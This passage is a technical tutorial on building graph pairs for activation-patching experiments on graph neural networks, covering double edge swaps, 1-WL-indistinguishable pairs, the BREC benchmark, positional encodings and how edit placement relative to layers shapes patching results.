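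Degree is also available in early layers. In *A Fair Comparison of Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification* (2019), supplying degrees as input features on social-network datasets reduced the number of layers most models needed by about one, perhaps because they otherwise use the first layer to compute degree. *Do graph neural network states contain graph properties?* (2024) reports that a linear readout of a graph convolutional network's first layer explained 50% of the variation in node degree but only 6% of the variation in clustering (how often a node's neighbours share edges). This result doesn't show whether the network uses the degree information present in that layer.

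Whether a model benefits from learning a shortcut depends on the training data. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Graph Classification Datasets in Benchmarks for Assessing GNNs* (2024) attributes simple methods' good scores on some datasets to correlations between the labels and basic properties such as average degree and edge count. An experimenter can calculate the same correlations before choosing an edit. If edge count predicts the label, flipping a single edge is risky because the model may respond to the change in edge count.

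Another test is to rewire the whole graph with many swaps. In *A Diagnostic Protocol for GNNs in Electricity Load Forecasting*, Campagne, Amara-Ouali and colleagues (2026) forecast demand on 500 low-voltage power lines in the UK. Adding edges to an otherwise identical network improved the forecasts slightly, and at least half of that gain disappeared when they rewired the graph with degrees fixed. Only that part of the gain depended on having the right neighbours.

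The amount of rewiring matters in such a test. Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, studied a recurrent network whose connections follow the fruit fly's visual system. The fly's wiring gave slightly lower activity than a random graph with the same number of edges, but this advantage disappeared when the random graph also had the same degrees. However, Dhiman made only 0.17 swaps per edge. Each swap moves two edges, so at least about two thirds of the original connections were still in place, and similar results were to be expected.

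### Finding a suitable swap

The following procedure produces a pair from a clean graph:

1. Pick two edges at random, and pick one of the two ways to reconnect their four ends.
2. Reject the swap if it creates a self-loop (an edge from a node to itself) or duplicates an existing edge.
3. Compute the target property, and reject the swap if the property hasn't changed.
4. Compare other statistics of the two graphs, and prefer the swaps that change them least.
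5. Run the network on both graphs, and check that the outputs differ.

The house's six edges make 15 pairs, and each pair can be reconnected in two ways, so there are 30 possible proposals. Nine create a self-loop, nine return the same graph and eight duplicate an edge. For example, reconnecting a–b and c–d as a–c and b–d fails because both edges already exist. Of the four valid swaps, three produce another house with the nodes in different places, and only one produces K(2,3). The three houses are useless for a graph-level property because they are isomorphic to the original. If the target property is whether r belongs to a triangle, two of them also qualify. In a graph this small, it's easier to list every swap than to draw them at random.

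Rejecting duplicate edges is right only if the data can't contain them. Fosdick and colleagues tested whether 17 barn swallows interacted more with birds of similar colour. The result was significant when they merged repeated meetings into single edges (p = 0.001), but not when they kept each meeting as a separate edge (p = 0.852).

If edges have weights or types, the swap also has to assign weights or types to the new edges. Swapping two edges with the same weight keeps each node's total weight fixed. In a molecule, swapping two single bonds preserves the number of bonds at each atom, though the result may still be chemically implausible. Fosdick and colleagues describe the general problem of randomising a weighted graph while preserving both degrees and total weights as open.

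Some controls need a random sample of all graphs with the given degrees, for example to see how much the output varies among them. Fosdick and colleagues' algorithm repeats steps 1 and 2, and whenever it rejects a swap, it counts the current graph again as the next sample. They note that incorrect algorithms tend to omit this step.

With the house's degrees (3 for a and b, 2 for the other nodes), exactly seven graphs are possible: six houses and K(2,3). Each house has four valid swaps, and K(2,3) has six. A sampler that ignores rejected swaps visits each graph in proportion to its number of valid swaps, so it returns K(2,3) 20% of the time instead of 14% (one in seven).

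With the correct rule, repeated swaps can reach every graph with the same degrees, and a long run samples them uniformly. The number of swaps needed is not fully understood for general degrees, but Fosdick and colleagues say it tends to be reasonable in practice. If the graph must stay connected, the sampler can also reject any swap that disconnects it, as *Facets of Random Symmetric Edge Polytopes, Degree Sequences, and Clustering* (2022) does.

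### What fixed degrees leave free

The dk-series in *Quantifying randomness in real networks* (2015) is a convenient checklist for step 4. It starts with the average degree, then adds the degree distribution, the degrees at the two ends of each edge, and then clustering and larger subgraphs. A double edge swap is guaranteed to preserve only the average degree and the degree distribution.

| Statistic | House | K(2,3) |
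|---|---|---|
| Average degree | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Edges between nodes of equal degree | 2 | 0 |
| Triangles | 1 | 0 |
| Four-node cycles | 1 | 3 |
| Average distance between nodes | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The thresholded network responded to the difference in the second row. In a larger graph, you can often avoid this difference by choosing edges a–b and c–d such that b and d have the same degree. The new edges a–d and b–c then join the same combinations of degrees as the old ones. If a and c also have the same degree, every node keeps the same set of neighbour degrees, and the sum network's runs agree at layer 2 as well. With enough matching of this kind, a network cannot distinguish the original graph from the swapped one at all.

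The average distance stays the same here by luck. Cho, Kang and Kim (2026), in *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, built a recurrent network on the wiring of a male fruit fly's nervous system and compared it with rewired versions. They rewired much more thoroughly than Dhiman did, with five swaps per edge, leaving less than 1% of the original connections. The fly's wiring reached 92.8% accuracy on additions it hadn't seen in training, compared with 67.9% for the rewired versions. Something other than degree must therefore matter, but the swaps changed several things at once. The share of connections that run in both directions fell from 30% to about 0.5%, and the average shortest path from sensory to output nodes fell from 2.55 steps to 1.38. Cho and colleagues suggest separate controls that preserve each of these properties.

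A swap can also change connectivity. For example, replacing edges 1–2 and 4–5 in the path 1–2–3–4–5 with 1–5 and 2–4 creates the triangle 2–3–4 but disconnects nodes 1 and 5 from it. Any graph with these degrees that contains a triangle must be disconnected, because only nodes 2, 3 and 4 have the two edges a triangle requires, and the triangle uses all of them.

More constraints make suitable graphs harder to find. Fosdick and colleagues report that for some degree sequences, swaps that preserve the number of triangles can't reach every graph with that number, even if each swap involves three or four edges. This is a problem for uniform sampling, but less of one for building a pair, which needs only one suitable swap.

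### When a single flip is better

If the target property is the edge count, a node's degree or the presence of one particular edge, the experimenter should use a flip. A swap leaves the edge count and every node's degree unchanged, and a swap that adds or removes a particular edge also changes three others.

Some graphs have no valid swap. In a star, any two edges share the centre, and in a complete graph every new edge would be a duplicate. Other graphs have valid swaps that make no sense in their domain. Deleting a road from a map is plausible, since roads close, but a swap also adds two roads, possibly between distant towns. The new edges can also create shortcuts. If a–b and c–d are ten steps apart, the swap makes their endpoints neighbours, whereas a deletion never brings two nodes closer together. Choosing two edges that are already close together limits this effect.

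An experimenter who uses flips can estimate the effect of the lost edge with a control flip, which deletes an edge outside the triangle. The control edge's endpoints should have the same degrees as those of the triangle edge. In the network that adds up the layer-2 values, deleting a–b from the house lowers the output by 10, while deleting c–d lowers it by 6. The difference comes from the endpoints' degrees rather than the triangle, because this network responds only to degrees. Deleting an edge between two nodes of degree 3 reduces the sum of squared degrees by 2 × (9 − 4) = 10, and deleting one between two nodes of degree 2 reduces it by 2 × (4 − 1) = 6.

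## Graph pairs that message passing cannot tell apart

Some double edge swaps produce a graph on which a message-passing network computes exactly the same values as on the original. Patching between the two graphs can't locate a computation, because the outputs are the same. Experimenters can still use the pair to test the patching experiment itself, because they know in advance that no patch should have any effect.

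### The 1-WL test

The Weisfeiler-Lehman test, or 1-WL test, dates from 1968 and checks whether two graphs could be the same graph with its nodes renumbered. It gives each node a colour, which is only a label, and refines the colours in rounds:

1. Give nodes the same starting colour if they have the same features. Without features, all nodes start with one colour.
2. For each node, list its own colour and the colours of its neighbours, including repeats.
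3. Give two nodes the same new colour only if their lists match.
4. Count the nodes of each colour in both graphs. If the counts differ, the graphs are different. If not, return to step 2, and stop when a round creates no additional colours.

Steps 2 and 3 amount to one formula:

c_v(t+1) = HASH( c_v(t), {{ c_w(t) : w in N(v) }} )

Here c_v(t) is node v's colour after t rounds, the double braces mark a collection that can contain repeats, and HASH gives each distinct input a different colour.

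The test separates the house and K(2,3) from the previous section in its second round. After one round, both graphs have two nodes with the colour for degree 3 and three with the colour for degree 2. In the second round, node a's neighbours have degrees 3, 2 and 2 in the house but 2, 2 and 2 in K(2,3), so node a gets a different colour in each graph. In the network that summed neighbours' values, the two graphs also first differed at layer 2.

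This is because a message-passing layer uses the same information as a round of the test. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, proved that if a message-passing network gives two graphs different outputs, the test separates them too. Morris, Ritzert and colleagues (2018), in *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Neural*, proved the version for single nodes, which patching needs. Two nodes with the same colour after t rounds have the same vector after t layers, whatever the weights.

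The proof goes one layer at a time. If two nodes have the same colour after a round, they had the same colour before it, and their neighbours can be paired so that the two nodes in each pair also had the same colour. If equal colours meant equal vectors up to that point, the next layer applies the same functions to identical inputs at both nodes, so their new vectors are equal too. To compare nodes in different graphs, we can treat the two graphs as disconnected parts of one larger graph.

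For the result to hold, nodes may share a starting colour only if their features are identical, and the lists in step 2 must include any edge features. Xu and colleagues also assume that node features come from a countable set, such as atom types. They need this for the converse, that a network can match the test if its aggregation, update and pooling steps never map different inputs to the same result. Taking a mean or maximum breaks that condition, so many networks distinguish fewer graphs than the test does. The upper bound requires only that equal inputs give equal outputs.

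In graph convolutional networks, messages depend on the sender's degree, so a node's vector after t layers can reflect colours from round t + 1. This makes no difference for graphs whose colours agree in every round.

### Two pairs made by one swap

The first pair starts from a cycle through nodes 1 to 6. Replacing edges 3–4 and 6–1 with 1–3 and 4–6 produces two separate triangles, 1–2–3 and 4–5–6. Every node in both graphs has two neighbours, so all nodes start with the same colour and still share one colour after every round. More generally, the survey *Weisfeiler and Leman go Machine Learning* (2021) notes that the test can't distinguish any two graphs of the same size in which all nodes have the same degree.

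The second pair starts from the triangles 1–2–3 and 4–5–6 joined by the edge 3–4. That edge is a bridge, meaning that removing it would disconnect the graph. Replacing edges 1–2 and 5–6 with 1–5 and 2–6 produces two squares that share the edge 3–4, which is no longer a bridge because the new edges connect its ends by other routes.

Here the first round does split the nodes, giving nodes 3 and 4 one colour (B) and the other four another (A). In both graphs, every A node has one A neighbour and one B neighbour, while every B node has two A neighbours and one B neighbour. The second round therefore splits the nodes no further, and in every round each node has the same colour before and after the swap.

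| | 6-cycle | Two triangles | Joined triangles | Joined squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edges | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Colours at the end | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Connected parts | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Triangles | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Bridges | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2023) constructed families of such pairs in *Rethinking the Expressive Power of GNNs via Graph Biconnectivity* and concluded that ordinary message passing can't determine whether a graph has a bridge. Classical algorithms find bridges in time proportional to the size of the graph, so the difficulty isn't the amount of computation.

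Both pairs also show that no ordinary message-passing network can detect triangles in all graphs if the nodes have no distinguishing features. If such a network does well on a triangle dataset, it must be using some other property that correlates with triangles in that data.

### A control with a known answer

Suppose a node correspondence π matches each node v of the corrupted graph with a clean node π(v) of the same colour in every round. Then, at every layer,

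h_v(t) in the corrupted run = h_π(v)(t) in the clean run

A patch therefore overwrites a value with an identical one, whether it covers one neuron, one node or any set of nodes, and whether the experiment uses noising or denoising. The outputs of the clean and corrupted runs are equal too, so recovery would be 0/0. The experimenter should instead report the raw difference m_patched − m_corrupted, which should be zero.

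The bridge pair is a better test of the node correspondence than the 6-cycle pair. All nodes in the 6-cycle pair hold the same value, so even a completely scrambled correspondence passes. On both graphs in the bridge pair, the network that starts every node at 1, sums neighbours' values for two layers and adds up the results outputs 34. If the code mistakenly copies node 1's layer-1 value of 2 into node 3, whose correct value is 3, the output falls to 31.

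Passing this test doesn't prove that the correspondence is right. Of the 720 ways to match the six nodes, 48 preserve the colours, and the test can't tell these apart. For example, it wouldn't detect that nodes 1 and 2 had been exchanged.

A nonzero difference means that one of the assumptions is false or that there is a mistake in the code.

| Possible cause | How to check |
|---|---|
| Node identifiers | Give all nodes the same features and repeat |
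| Positional encodings | Replace them with a constant and repeat |
| Random features | Run the same graph twice and compare |
| Numerical noise | Repeat with higher precision, which should shrink the difference |
| Wrong node correspondence | Check that matched nodes have the same 1-WL colour |
| Faulty edge edit | Recount the degrees from the stored edges |

Node identifiers are features that differ from node to node, such as the position numbers in He and colleagues' benchmark. Marking a single node is enough to let the network tell the two graphs apart. Suppose node 1 starts at 2 instead of 1 in both the 6-cycle and the triangles, and the network again sums neighbours' values twice. Node 2 then ends with 4 in the cycle but 5 in the triangles. The pooled sum is 28 in both cases, so it's safer to compare the vectors node by node than to compare only the final outputs, which would miss the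 difference.

Graph software often stores each undirected edge as two directed edges, so it is easy to make a faulty edit. If the code inserts 1→5 and 2→6 but not 5→1 and 6→2, nodes 1 and 2 each receive one message too few.

Zero effects don't rule out identifiers, because a network can learn to ignore them. Bechler-Speicher, Eliasof and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utilization of Unique Node Identifiers in Graph Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer network to decide whether a node belongs to a triangle. It reached 75.35% accuracy when every node had the same feature, and 74.87% with fresh random features on every run, which in principle make the task solvable. Its predictions rarely changed when they redrew the random features, so it had apparently learned to ignore them. Adding a training penalty for results that varied with the random features raised accuracy to 88.45%. To find out whether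 a network receives identifiers, an experimenter should inspect its inputs as well as run the control.

### BREC: 400 ready-made pairs

*An Empirical Study of Realized GNN Expressiveness* (Wang and Zhang, 2024) provides a larger set of such graphs, the BREC benchmark. It has 400 pairs that the 1-WL test can't separate, with 10 to 198 nodes per graph and identical features on every node. The pairs come in four families, and their difficulty depends on which stronger tests can separate them. A k-WL test colours ordered groups of k nodes instead of single nodes, and from k = 3 upwards, each test is more powerful than the one before.

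| Family | Pairs | Kind of graph | Separated by 3-WL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 60 | Small graphs with unequal degrees | 60 |
| Regular | 140 | All nodes have the same degree | 50 |
| Extension | 100 | Difficulty between 1-WL and 3-WL | 100 |
| CFI | 100 | Built to defeat tests as strong as 4-WL | 60 |

The regular family includes the 4×4 rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph. Both have 16 nodes of degree 6, and any two nodes share exactly two neighbours. Every node therefore belongs to six triangles in both graphs, so even a network that receives triangle counts as features can't tell them apart. The pair is therefore a useful control for such networks, which can distinguish the graphs in each of the two six-node pairs.

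The graphs in a BREC pair needn't be edited copies of each other, so the benchmark doesn't supply a natural node correspondence. Any colour-preserving correspondence works for the zero-effect control, but to trace a property to particular nodes, the experimenter would still need a reason to match one node with another.

BREC also provides evidence on numerical noise. Computers round intermediate results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Wang and Zhang compared graphs with renumbered copies of themselves, which a network should treat as identical, and counted a pair as distinguished if the outputs differed by more than a fixed threshold. A network called PPGN wrongly distinguished 189 of 400 graphs from their copies at a threshold of 0.0001, and 107 at a threshold of 0.1. DropGNN, which randomly drops nodes, did so for all 400 at both thresholds.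 Wang and Zhang had trained these networks to push the outputs for two graphs apart, so the errors may be larger than in ordinary use, but they show that a small fixed threshold isn't safe.

Their solution has two parts. They make q renumbered copies of each graph, run the network on all of them and compute q differences between the outputs for the two graphs. With d̄ as the average difference and S as the covariance matrix, which measures how the differences vary, they calculate

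T² = q · d̄ᵀ S⁻¹ d̄

A large T² means the average difference is large compared with the noise. The reliability check repeats the calculation with a graph and its renumbered copies. A pair counts as distinguished only if T² exceeds a threshold for the two different graphs and stays below it for the renumbered copies.

The same check can be used in a patching experiment. Patching between a graph and a renumbered copy, with the nodes correctly matched, shows how large the raw differences get from rounding alone. Differences on a 1-WL-equivalent pair should be no larger.

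### Using the pairs to test positional encodings

Many newer networks can separate these pairs because they receive positional encodings, which are numbers computed from the whole graph and supplied as features of nodes or pairs of nodes. Graph transformers, in which each node can take in information from every other node and not only its neighbours, rely heavily on these encodings. According to *k-Maximum Inner Product Attention for Graph Transformers* (2026), the encodings, not the transformer, let several of these networks separate graphs that the 1-WL test cannot. A sufficiently expressive message-passing network with the same encodings would separate the same graphs. *Generalizable Insights for Graph Transformers in Theory and Practice* (2025) reports that each of four common encodings, two based on random walks and two on eigenvectors, lets a graph transformer distinguish more graphs.

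For example, a random-walk encoding can give each node the probability that a walker who starts there and moves to a random neighbour at each step is back after three steps. This probability is 1/6 at every node in the joined triangles and 0 at every node in the joined squares, where a return always takes an even number of steps.

If this feature is the only input, any gap between the two runs must come from it. A network with a single layer that sums neighbours' features, followed by sum pooling, outputs 14/6 for the triangles and 0 for the squares. Patching the feature of node 3 or 4 gives a recovery of 3/14, or 0.21, and patching the feature of any other node gives 0.14. Patching all six features gives a recovery of exactly 1 despite the changed edges, which did not happen in the earlier example with a deleted edge.

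Patching between the two graphs must have no effect without the encoding, so a nonzero effect with the encoding shows that the network uses it. Patching at later layers shows which nodes carry the information. Restoring all nodes gives full recovery only if clean nodes of the same colour also have the same encoding, as they do here by symmetry.

This test can't identify which property the encoding conveys. The joined triangles and the joined squares differ in their triangle counts as well as in whether they have a bridge, so a network given those counts would separate them without recognising bridges. Zhang and colleagues prove that, whichever connected substructures such a network counts, it can't distinguish some graphs with bridges from some graphs without. To rule out triangles, we can start with two 5-cycles joined by an edge and replace the edge opposite the bridge in each cycle with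 two edges between the cycles, which gives two 6-cycles that share an edge. Neither graph contains a triangle or a square, and 1-WL still can't separate them, but shortest-path distances can. Zhang and colleagues prove that a version of 1-WL that uses these distances identifies every bridge.

Whether an encoding separates a pair of graphs also depends on how much of the encoding the network receives. *Understanding Truncated Positional Encodings for Graph Neural Networks* (Flora, Black and colleagues, 2026) studies encodings based on the eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian, the matrix with degrees on the diagonal and −1 for each edge. Practitioners often keep only the first few groups of eigenvectors, called eigenspaces, to save time and memory.

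| Encoding | BREC pairs separated | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First eigenspace | Under 1% | Flora and colleagues |
| First 2 eigenspaces | 32% | Flora and colleagues |
| First 7 eigenspaces | 48% | Flora and colleagues |
| Resistance distance | 54.25% | Flora and colleagues |
| Biharmonic distance | 55% | Flora and colleagues |
| Shortest-path distance | 19.8% | Wang and Zhang |

Resistance distance treats edges as electrical resistors and measures the resistance between two nodes. Biharmonic distance is a related measure. The last row comes from a different graph transformer, so it isn't strictly comparable with the other rows.

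The first eigenspace fails almost completely because, in a connected graph, it assigns the same number to every pair of nodes, and that number depends only on the size of the graph. It can't separate the bridge pair, but it does separate the 6-cycle from the two triangles because the triangles aren't connected to each other. The second eigenvalue separates the bridge pair, since it is 0.44 for the joined triangles and 1 for the joined squares. Flora and colleagues also prove that a network that relies on truncated eigenspaces alone cannot distinguish some graphs that 1-WL can. Before interpreting a zero effect, an experimenter should therefore compute the encoding on both graphs and check that it differs.

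Even when two graphs have different encodings, the network may fail to use the difference. Ma, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Plain Transformers Can be Powerful Graph Learners*, gave a graph transformer random-walk probabilities for every pair of nodes, and it separated 218 of the 400 BREC pairs. Passing the same probabilities through sine and cosine functions, which adds no information about the graph but makes small differences easier to learn, raised this to 234. BREC scores also come from training a network on one pair at a time. A network trained on molecules or road maps may use its encodings less, so the positive test has to be run on the trained network under study.

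### Pairs that look more like real data

The weakness of these pairs is that few real graphs are so symmetric. Zopf (2022), in *1-WL Expressiveness Is (Almost) All You Need*, tested 11 standard datasets after removing the effect of duplicate graphs. In ten of them, one round of 1-WL gave more than 94% of the graphs a set of colours that no other graph shared. In the eleventh, the molecule dataset MUTAG, the figure was 32% after one round and 96% after three. For random graphs, the chance that 1-WL identifies a graph approaches 1 as the number of nodes grows.

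Using unusual graphs matters little for the negative control, because the equality holds for all weights and all inputs. A wrong correspondence or a hidden identifier is as much of a problem on an unusual graph as on a normal one. The positive test is more vulnerable, because a trained network may respond to an unusual graph in ways it never would to a normal one.

Some real molecules form such pairs. The two joined 5-cycles and the two 6-cycles with a shared edge are the carbon skeletons of bicyclopentyl and decalin, both with the formula C₁₀H₁₈. A network that receives only atom types, hydrogen counts and single bonds can't tell them apart. If its inputs also state whether each bond belongs to a ring, it can, because the central bond is in a ring in decalin but not in bicyclopentyl.

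*Neighborhood Structure Configuration Models* (Stamm, Strohmaier and colleagues, 2022) gives a way to make such pairs from large irregular networks. The method runs the 1-WL test for a chosen number of rounds and then swaps only edges whose endpoints have matching colours. This extends the degree matching described earlier, since each node gets a new neighbour of the same colour as the old one. Matching the colours from round t − 1 preserves all colours up to round t. For a graph neural network with L layers, matching the colours from round L − 1 is therefore enough, except that a graph convolutional network requires matching those from round L.

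Stamm and colleagues applied this to networks as large as a social network with 1.6 million nodes. Preserving one or two rounds usually left many edges that could be rewired. Preserving more rounds reduced that number, only moderately in a network of scientific collaborations but sharply in a citation network. A zero-effect pair needs only one suitable swap, though the experimenter still has to find one that changes the target property.

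Node features make these pairs harder to construct because the features must match too. If every node has a unique feature vector, no two nodes share a colour and no swap qualifies. The experimenter can then give all nodes the same features for the control, which tests the patching code but provides little evidence about how the network processes its usual inputs.

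## Where to place the edit relative to the target node and the layers

A message-passing network moves information one edge per layer. The distance between an edit and the target node, whose output the experimenter measures, therefore determines whether the edit can affect that output, which patching sites can show an effect, and how many layers the edit disturbs.

### How far an edit reaches

Let d(u, v) be the number of edges on the shortest path between nodes u and v, and let h_v(l) be v's vector after l layers. If an edit changes only the features of node u, only u's vector differs before the first layer. Each layer computes a node's new vector from its own vector and its neighbours', so the difference can spread by at most one edge per layer. Therefore, h_v(l) can differ between the two graphs only if d(u, v) ≤ l.

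An edge flip starts one layer later. If the edit adds or deletes a–b, all nodes have the same vectors before the first layer in both runs. In that layer, only a and b have a different set of neighbours, so only they can change. After layer l, the difference can have reached only nodes with

min( d(v, a), d(v, b) ) ≤ l − 1

This distance is the same in the clean and corrupted graphs, because the shortest path to the nearer endpoint never uses a–b itself.

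According to Navuluru and colleagues, limits of this kind require that the message along an edge depend only on the vectors of its two endpoints and the edge's own features, and that each node's update use only that node's values. An edge feature computed from the whole graph, such as a sum over all nodes, breaks the limit even though it belongs to a single edge.

Edge flips also exceed the limit in graph convolutional networks, but only by one step. These networks divide each message by the square root of the product of the two nodes' degrees, so deleting a–b also changes the messages that a and b send to their other neighbours in the first layer. GraphSAGE with mean aggregation and GIN, two other common architectures, don't have this problem, because GraphSAGE divides only by the receiving node's degree and GIN adds up messages without scaling them. A double edge swap avoids the extra step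 in all three, because it leaves every degree unchanged.

| Edit | Nodes that can differ after layer l |
|---|---|
| Feature change at u | Within l steps of u |
| Edge flip | Within l − 1 steps of the nearer endpoint |
| Edge flip in a graph convolutional network | Within l steps of the nearer endpoint |
| Double edge swap | Within l − 1 steps of the nearest of the four endpoints |

These are upper bounds, because some nodes within reach of a change keep their old vectors. With maximum aggregation, for example, a new neighbour has no effect if its values are below the current maximum. *InkStream* (2023) uses these unchanged vectors when updating a network's outputs after its graph changes.

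In real graphs, the number of nodes within reach varies widely. In *RIPPLE++*, Naman, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found that with a three-layer network, a single update affected about 100 nodes (0.06%) in a citation graph with 169,000 nodes and an average degree of 6.9, and about 17,500 (0.7%) in a graph of 2.5 million products with an average degree of 50.5.

### Which patching sites can matter

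Most of those nodes are irrelevant to any one target node. A patch at node v after layer l can change the target's output only if the edit has already reached v and v's vector can still reach the target z in the remaining layers. For an edge flip, this requires

min( d(v, a), d(v, b) ) ≤ l − 1 and d(v, z) ≤ L − l

where L is the number of layers.

In this example, the clean graph is the path 0–1–2–3–4, and the corrupted graph is the same path without the edge 2–3. The network has three layers, and the target is node 0. Every node starts at 1, and each layer adds the neighbours' values to the node's own value. The table gives the clean value followed by the corrupted one.

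| After layer | Node 0 | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 3 | **3, 2** | 3, 2 | 2, 2 |
| 2 | 5, 5 | **8, 7** | 9, 5 | 8, 4 | 5, 4 |
| 3 | **13, 12** | 22, 17 | 25, 12 | 22, 8 | 13, 8 |

The useful sites, in bold, are node 2 after layer 1, node 1 after layer 2 and node 0 after layer 3. Patching any one of them gives a recovery of 1, and patching any of the other 12 gives 0. The edit hasn't yet reached four of those 12. At the other eight, the patch changes the value, sometimes by a lot, but too late to affect the target or on the wrong side of the deleted edge. So a large difference between the two runs at a site isn't evidence that the site matters for the target.

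An edit closer to the target leaves more useful sites. If the edit deletes edge 1–2 instead, denoising has four useful sites: node 1 after layers 1 and 2, and node 0 after layers 2 and 3. Noising has a fifth, node 2 after layer 1, because the clean graph still has edge 1–2, which carries node 2's value to node 1. The distance to the target therefore has to be measured in the graph that the patched run uses.

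### Edges act again at every layer

An edited node feature in a graph network enters the computation once, at the input, like an edited word in a language model. An edited edge acts at every layer, because each layer sends messages along the edges and uses the edge features to compute them. This is true even of the corruption that He and colleagues use for shortest paths, which keeps all edges but sets their weights to zero.

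*Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) draws the computation as a layered graph in which every edge of the input graph has a separate copy for each layer. This makes it easy to count the layers in which an edit can affect the target. Suppose the network has L layers and the nearer endpoint of a flipped edge is d steps from the target. A message that crosses the edge in layer l needs d more layers to reach the target, so it arrives in time only if l + d ≤ L. The edge can therefore act in layers 1 to L − d, and an edge at distance L − 1 can act only in layer 1.

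Restoring every node's vector after layer l undoes the edge's effect in layers 1 to l but not in later layers. Full recovery is certain only if l is at least L − d. In the path network, where the clean output at node 0 is 13, deleting each edge in turn gives the following results.

| Deleted edge | Distance to node 0 | Layers in which it acts | Corrupted output | R, all nodes restored after layer 1 | R, all nodes restored after layer 2 |
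|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| 1–2 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 2–3 | 2 | 1 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| 3–4 | 3 | 0 | 13 | undefined | undefined |

The recovery in the first row is low (0.08) only because of the missing edge, since the network has the same function in every layer. Without this calculation, an experimenter might wrongly conclude that most of the network's computation happens after layer 1.

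In a graph convolutional network, a flip that doesn't touch the target acts in one more layer, for a total of L − d + 1, because the endpoint's neighbours also receive rescaled messages. For an edit to act in only one layer, the experimenter has to place the flip at distance L or use a double edge swap whose nearest endpoint is at distance L − 1.

The property being tested often limits where the edit can go. If the property is whether the target node belongs to a triangle, the edit has to break that triangle. Deleting one of the triangle's two edges that touch the target puts the edit at distance 0, where it acts in all L layers. Deleting the opposite edge puts the edit at distance 1, where it affects the target in one fewer layer, and leaves the target's degree unchanged.

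If an edit has to act several times, the experimenter can separate the layers' effects by deleting the edge from one layer's copy of the graph at a time. He, Rafiey and colleagues use this operation to explain predictions and call it layerwise occlusion. In the path network, removing 1–2 from layer 1 alone lowers the output from 13 to 10, and so does removing it from layer 2 alone. Removing it from layer 3 alone has no effect on node 0. Removing it from all three lowers the output to 8, a drop of 5 rather than 6, because one contribution crosses the edge twice and is counted in both single-layer drops. He, Rafiey and colleagues also prove that in a linear network, the effect of removing an edge from one layer equals the gradient of the output with respect to that edge's weight in that layer, so one backward pass gives all the single-layer effects.

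### Reporting which edges the later layers use

In the usual definition of patching, also given in the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the rest of the computation proceeds normally after the patch. In a denoising experiment, the later layers therefore use the corrupted graph.

Another option is to switch to the clean edges after the patched layer, so that the edit no longer acts in later layers. The unpatched comparison run then has to switch edges at the same point, or the effect of the switch will look like recovery. With edge 1–2 deleted in layer 1 only, this comparison run gives 10 instead of 8. Keeping the edited edges and switching to the clean ones can give different answers for the same site.

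| Patched after layer 1 | R, corrupted edges afterwards | R, clean edges afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Node 1 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| Node 2 | 0 | 0.33 |
| All nodes | 0.4 | 1 |

Node 2 has no effect in the middle column because the edge that would carry its value to node 1 is missing. With clean edges, the experiment measures how much of the first layer's damage each node carries, while with corrupted edges it measures how much of that damage patching can repair without restoring the edges. Both experiments are reasonable, but a recovery value is hard to interpret unless the experimenter reports which edges were used.

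A report of a patching experiment should state which edges and edge features the layers after the patch use, and which graph the comparison run uses. It should also state which graph those layers use for anything computed from the edges, such as positional encodings or the degrees in a graph convolutional network. Library code may compute degrees once and store them, so replacing only the edge list can mix the two graphs.

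### Weak influence from distant nodes

So far, the best place for an edit seems to be as far from the target as the network can reach, although an edit there changes the output only slightly. In the path network, deleting edge 0–1 changes the output by 12, deleting 1–2 changes it by 5, and deleting 2–3 changes it by 1.

The general problem is called over-squashing. The number of nodes within reach can grow exponentially with the number of layers, but each node's vector has a fixed size, so the network has to compress more and more information into the same space. *Graph Rewiring in GNNs to Mitigate Over-Squashing and Over-Smoothing* (2026) measures the influence of node u on node v with the size of a Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of one vector with respect to another:

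J(v, u) = ‖ ∂h_v(l) / ∂h_u(0) ‖

Over-squashing means that v's sensitivity to u falls rapidly with the distance between them. *Over-Squashing in GNNs and Causal Inference of Rewiring Strategies* (2025) divides this sensitivity by v's total sensitivity to all nodes to get u's share of the influence on v. For node 0 in the path network, the shares of nodes 0 to 4 are 31%, 38%, 23%, 8% and 0%.

Navuluru and colleagues report an upper bound on J that has two factors. One depends on how strongly the message and update functions can amplify a change. The other is an entry of the matrix Âʳ, where Â holds the scaled message weights of a graph convolutional network and r is the number of layers. For nodes 0 and 3 on the path and three layers, that entry is 0.045. Giving nodes 1, 2 and 3 eight extra neighbours each lowers it to 0.0018, although the distance is still 3. An edit that reaches the target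 through well-connected nodes can therefore have much less influence than one at the same distance on a sparse route. For the same reason, *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks under Edge Rewiring* (2020) suggests rewiring between high-degree nodes to keep the disturbance small, but such an edit is usually the wrong choice for a patching pair.

*Short-Range Oversquashing* (Mishayev, Amir and colleagues, 2025) shows that the term "oversquashing" is used for two different problems. In the paper's first task, a source node and a target node sit on opposite sides of a ring, r steps apart, and the network has to copy the source's label to the target. A graph convolutional network's accuracy and gradients both fell sharply as r grew. Limited capacity can't be the reason, since the paper proves that a network whose vectors don't grow with r can solve the task exactly. *Improving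 fine-grained expressivity of graph neural networks* (2026) also describes standard networks gradually failing on this ring task.

In the second task, n sources connect to n targets through one central node, and each target needs the label of the source with the same identifier, which is always two edges away. Accuracy fell as n grew, but the gradients shrank only slightly, so the difficulty here is the amount of information that has to pass through the central node. For patching, this means that an edit close to the target can still produce a weak signal, and that the network can use the information incorrectly even when the gradient stays large.

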